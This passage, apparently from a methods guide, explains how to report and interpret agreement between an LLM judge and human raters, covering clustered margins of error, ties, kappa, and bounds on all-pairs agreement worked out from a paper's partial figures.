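Drawing several comparisons from the same prompt can widen the margin of error considerably. If the 100 comparisons in the running table came from 100 different prompts, the margin around 64% would be about 9 points either way. If they came from 20 prompts with five comparisons each, and results on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large and the margin would be about 14 points. On MT-Bench, the 1,343 votes behind GPT-4's 66% came from only 80 questions, or about 17 votes per question.

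In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with computer-science expertise each compared one pair of AI-written research reports, with five people for each of 10 pairs. The judge agreed with 68% of their verdicts, and bootstrapping over the pairs gave an interval of 54% to 80%. The experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, which is within that interval, so the study doesn't establish that the judge agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other. The interval is also rough because there were only 10 pairs, and bootstrap intervals from so few clusters tend to be too narrow.

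### The running table as a model report

A complete report can be short. The paragraph below uses the running table and the second human rater introduced earlier. It also assumes one pair per prompt and an invented breakdown of the judge's ties:

> A human rater and the judge compared the same 100 pairs of answers, one pair per prompt, and chose A, B or tie. Every pair has equal weight. The three-way table gives all the counts. The human called 20 ties and the judge called 6. Another 10 pairs count as ties because the judge reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places. There were no invalid verdicts and no minimum score gap. The human and the judge agreed on 64% of all pairs (95% confidence interval 54–73%). Both picked a winner on 68 pairs (68% coverage) and agreed on 88% of those (78–94%). Cohen's kappa for the three verdicts was 0.43 (0.29–0.57). Under the same rules, a second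 human agreed with the first on 72% of all pairs (kappa 0.56) and on 89% of the 72 pairs where both picked a winner.

Kappa suits this report if the judge's three-way verdicts will be used to compare models, with ties counted. If a system will use the judge to choose which answer to show, the 82.5% agreement from breaking the judge's ties at random is more relevant.

The report also shows that 100 pairs are too few to establish a difference between the judge and the second human. The judge is 8 points lower, but the margin of error on that gap is about 13 points if the two figures are treated as independent.

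### Reading a paper that gives one figure

Many papers report only something like "88% agreement, excluding ties". Readers can often recover more from the counts. This procedure is inferred from the arithmetic of the three-way table:

1. **Find both counts.** Look for the number of comparisons behind the percentage and the number the researchers started with. Here they are 68 and 100.
2. **Calculate the matches.** 88% of 68 is 60, so the judge picked the opposite winner 8 times. With larger samples, rounding leaves a range.
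3. **Set limits on all-pairs agreement.** If none of the 32 dropped comparisons were matches, it would be 60/100 = 60%. If all of them were, it would be 92/100 = 92%.
4. **Use the tie counts if the paper gives them.** Adding the human's 20 ties to the judge's 16 counts every shared tie twice. The shared ties therefore number 20 + 16 − 32 = 4, and all-pairs agreement is exactly 64%.
5. **Check any kappa against the percentage.** If both cover the same comparisons, chance agreement is (agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa). For 64% and 0.43 this gives 37%, which is plausible for three verdicts. An implausible result suggests that one figure includes ties and the other doesn't.

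If a paper reports agreement both with and without ties, and the vote counts for each, readers can also calculate the agreement on the dropped votes by subtraction, as was done for MT-Bench.

The limits in step 3 can be wide. In the study of assistants that ask clarifying questions, the judge matched annotators on 41 of the 57 pairs left after removing 39 human ties. Agreement on all 96 pairs could be anywhere from 43% to 83%, depending on how many of those ties the judge's scores reproduced.

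Readers need the individual verdicts, as well as the counts, to work out how the ties arose, whether the dropped pairs were harder, and what a different threshold would have given. They also need them to check whether the judge's errors favour one model and how much results on the same prompt vary together. If a paper gives a percentage without counts, readers can't set useful limits on all-pairs agreement, because a reported 88% might cover nearly every comparison or only a small fraction of them.
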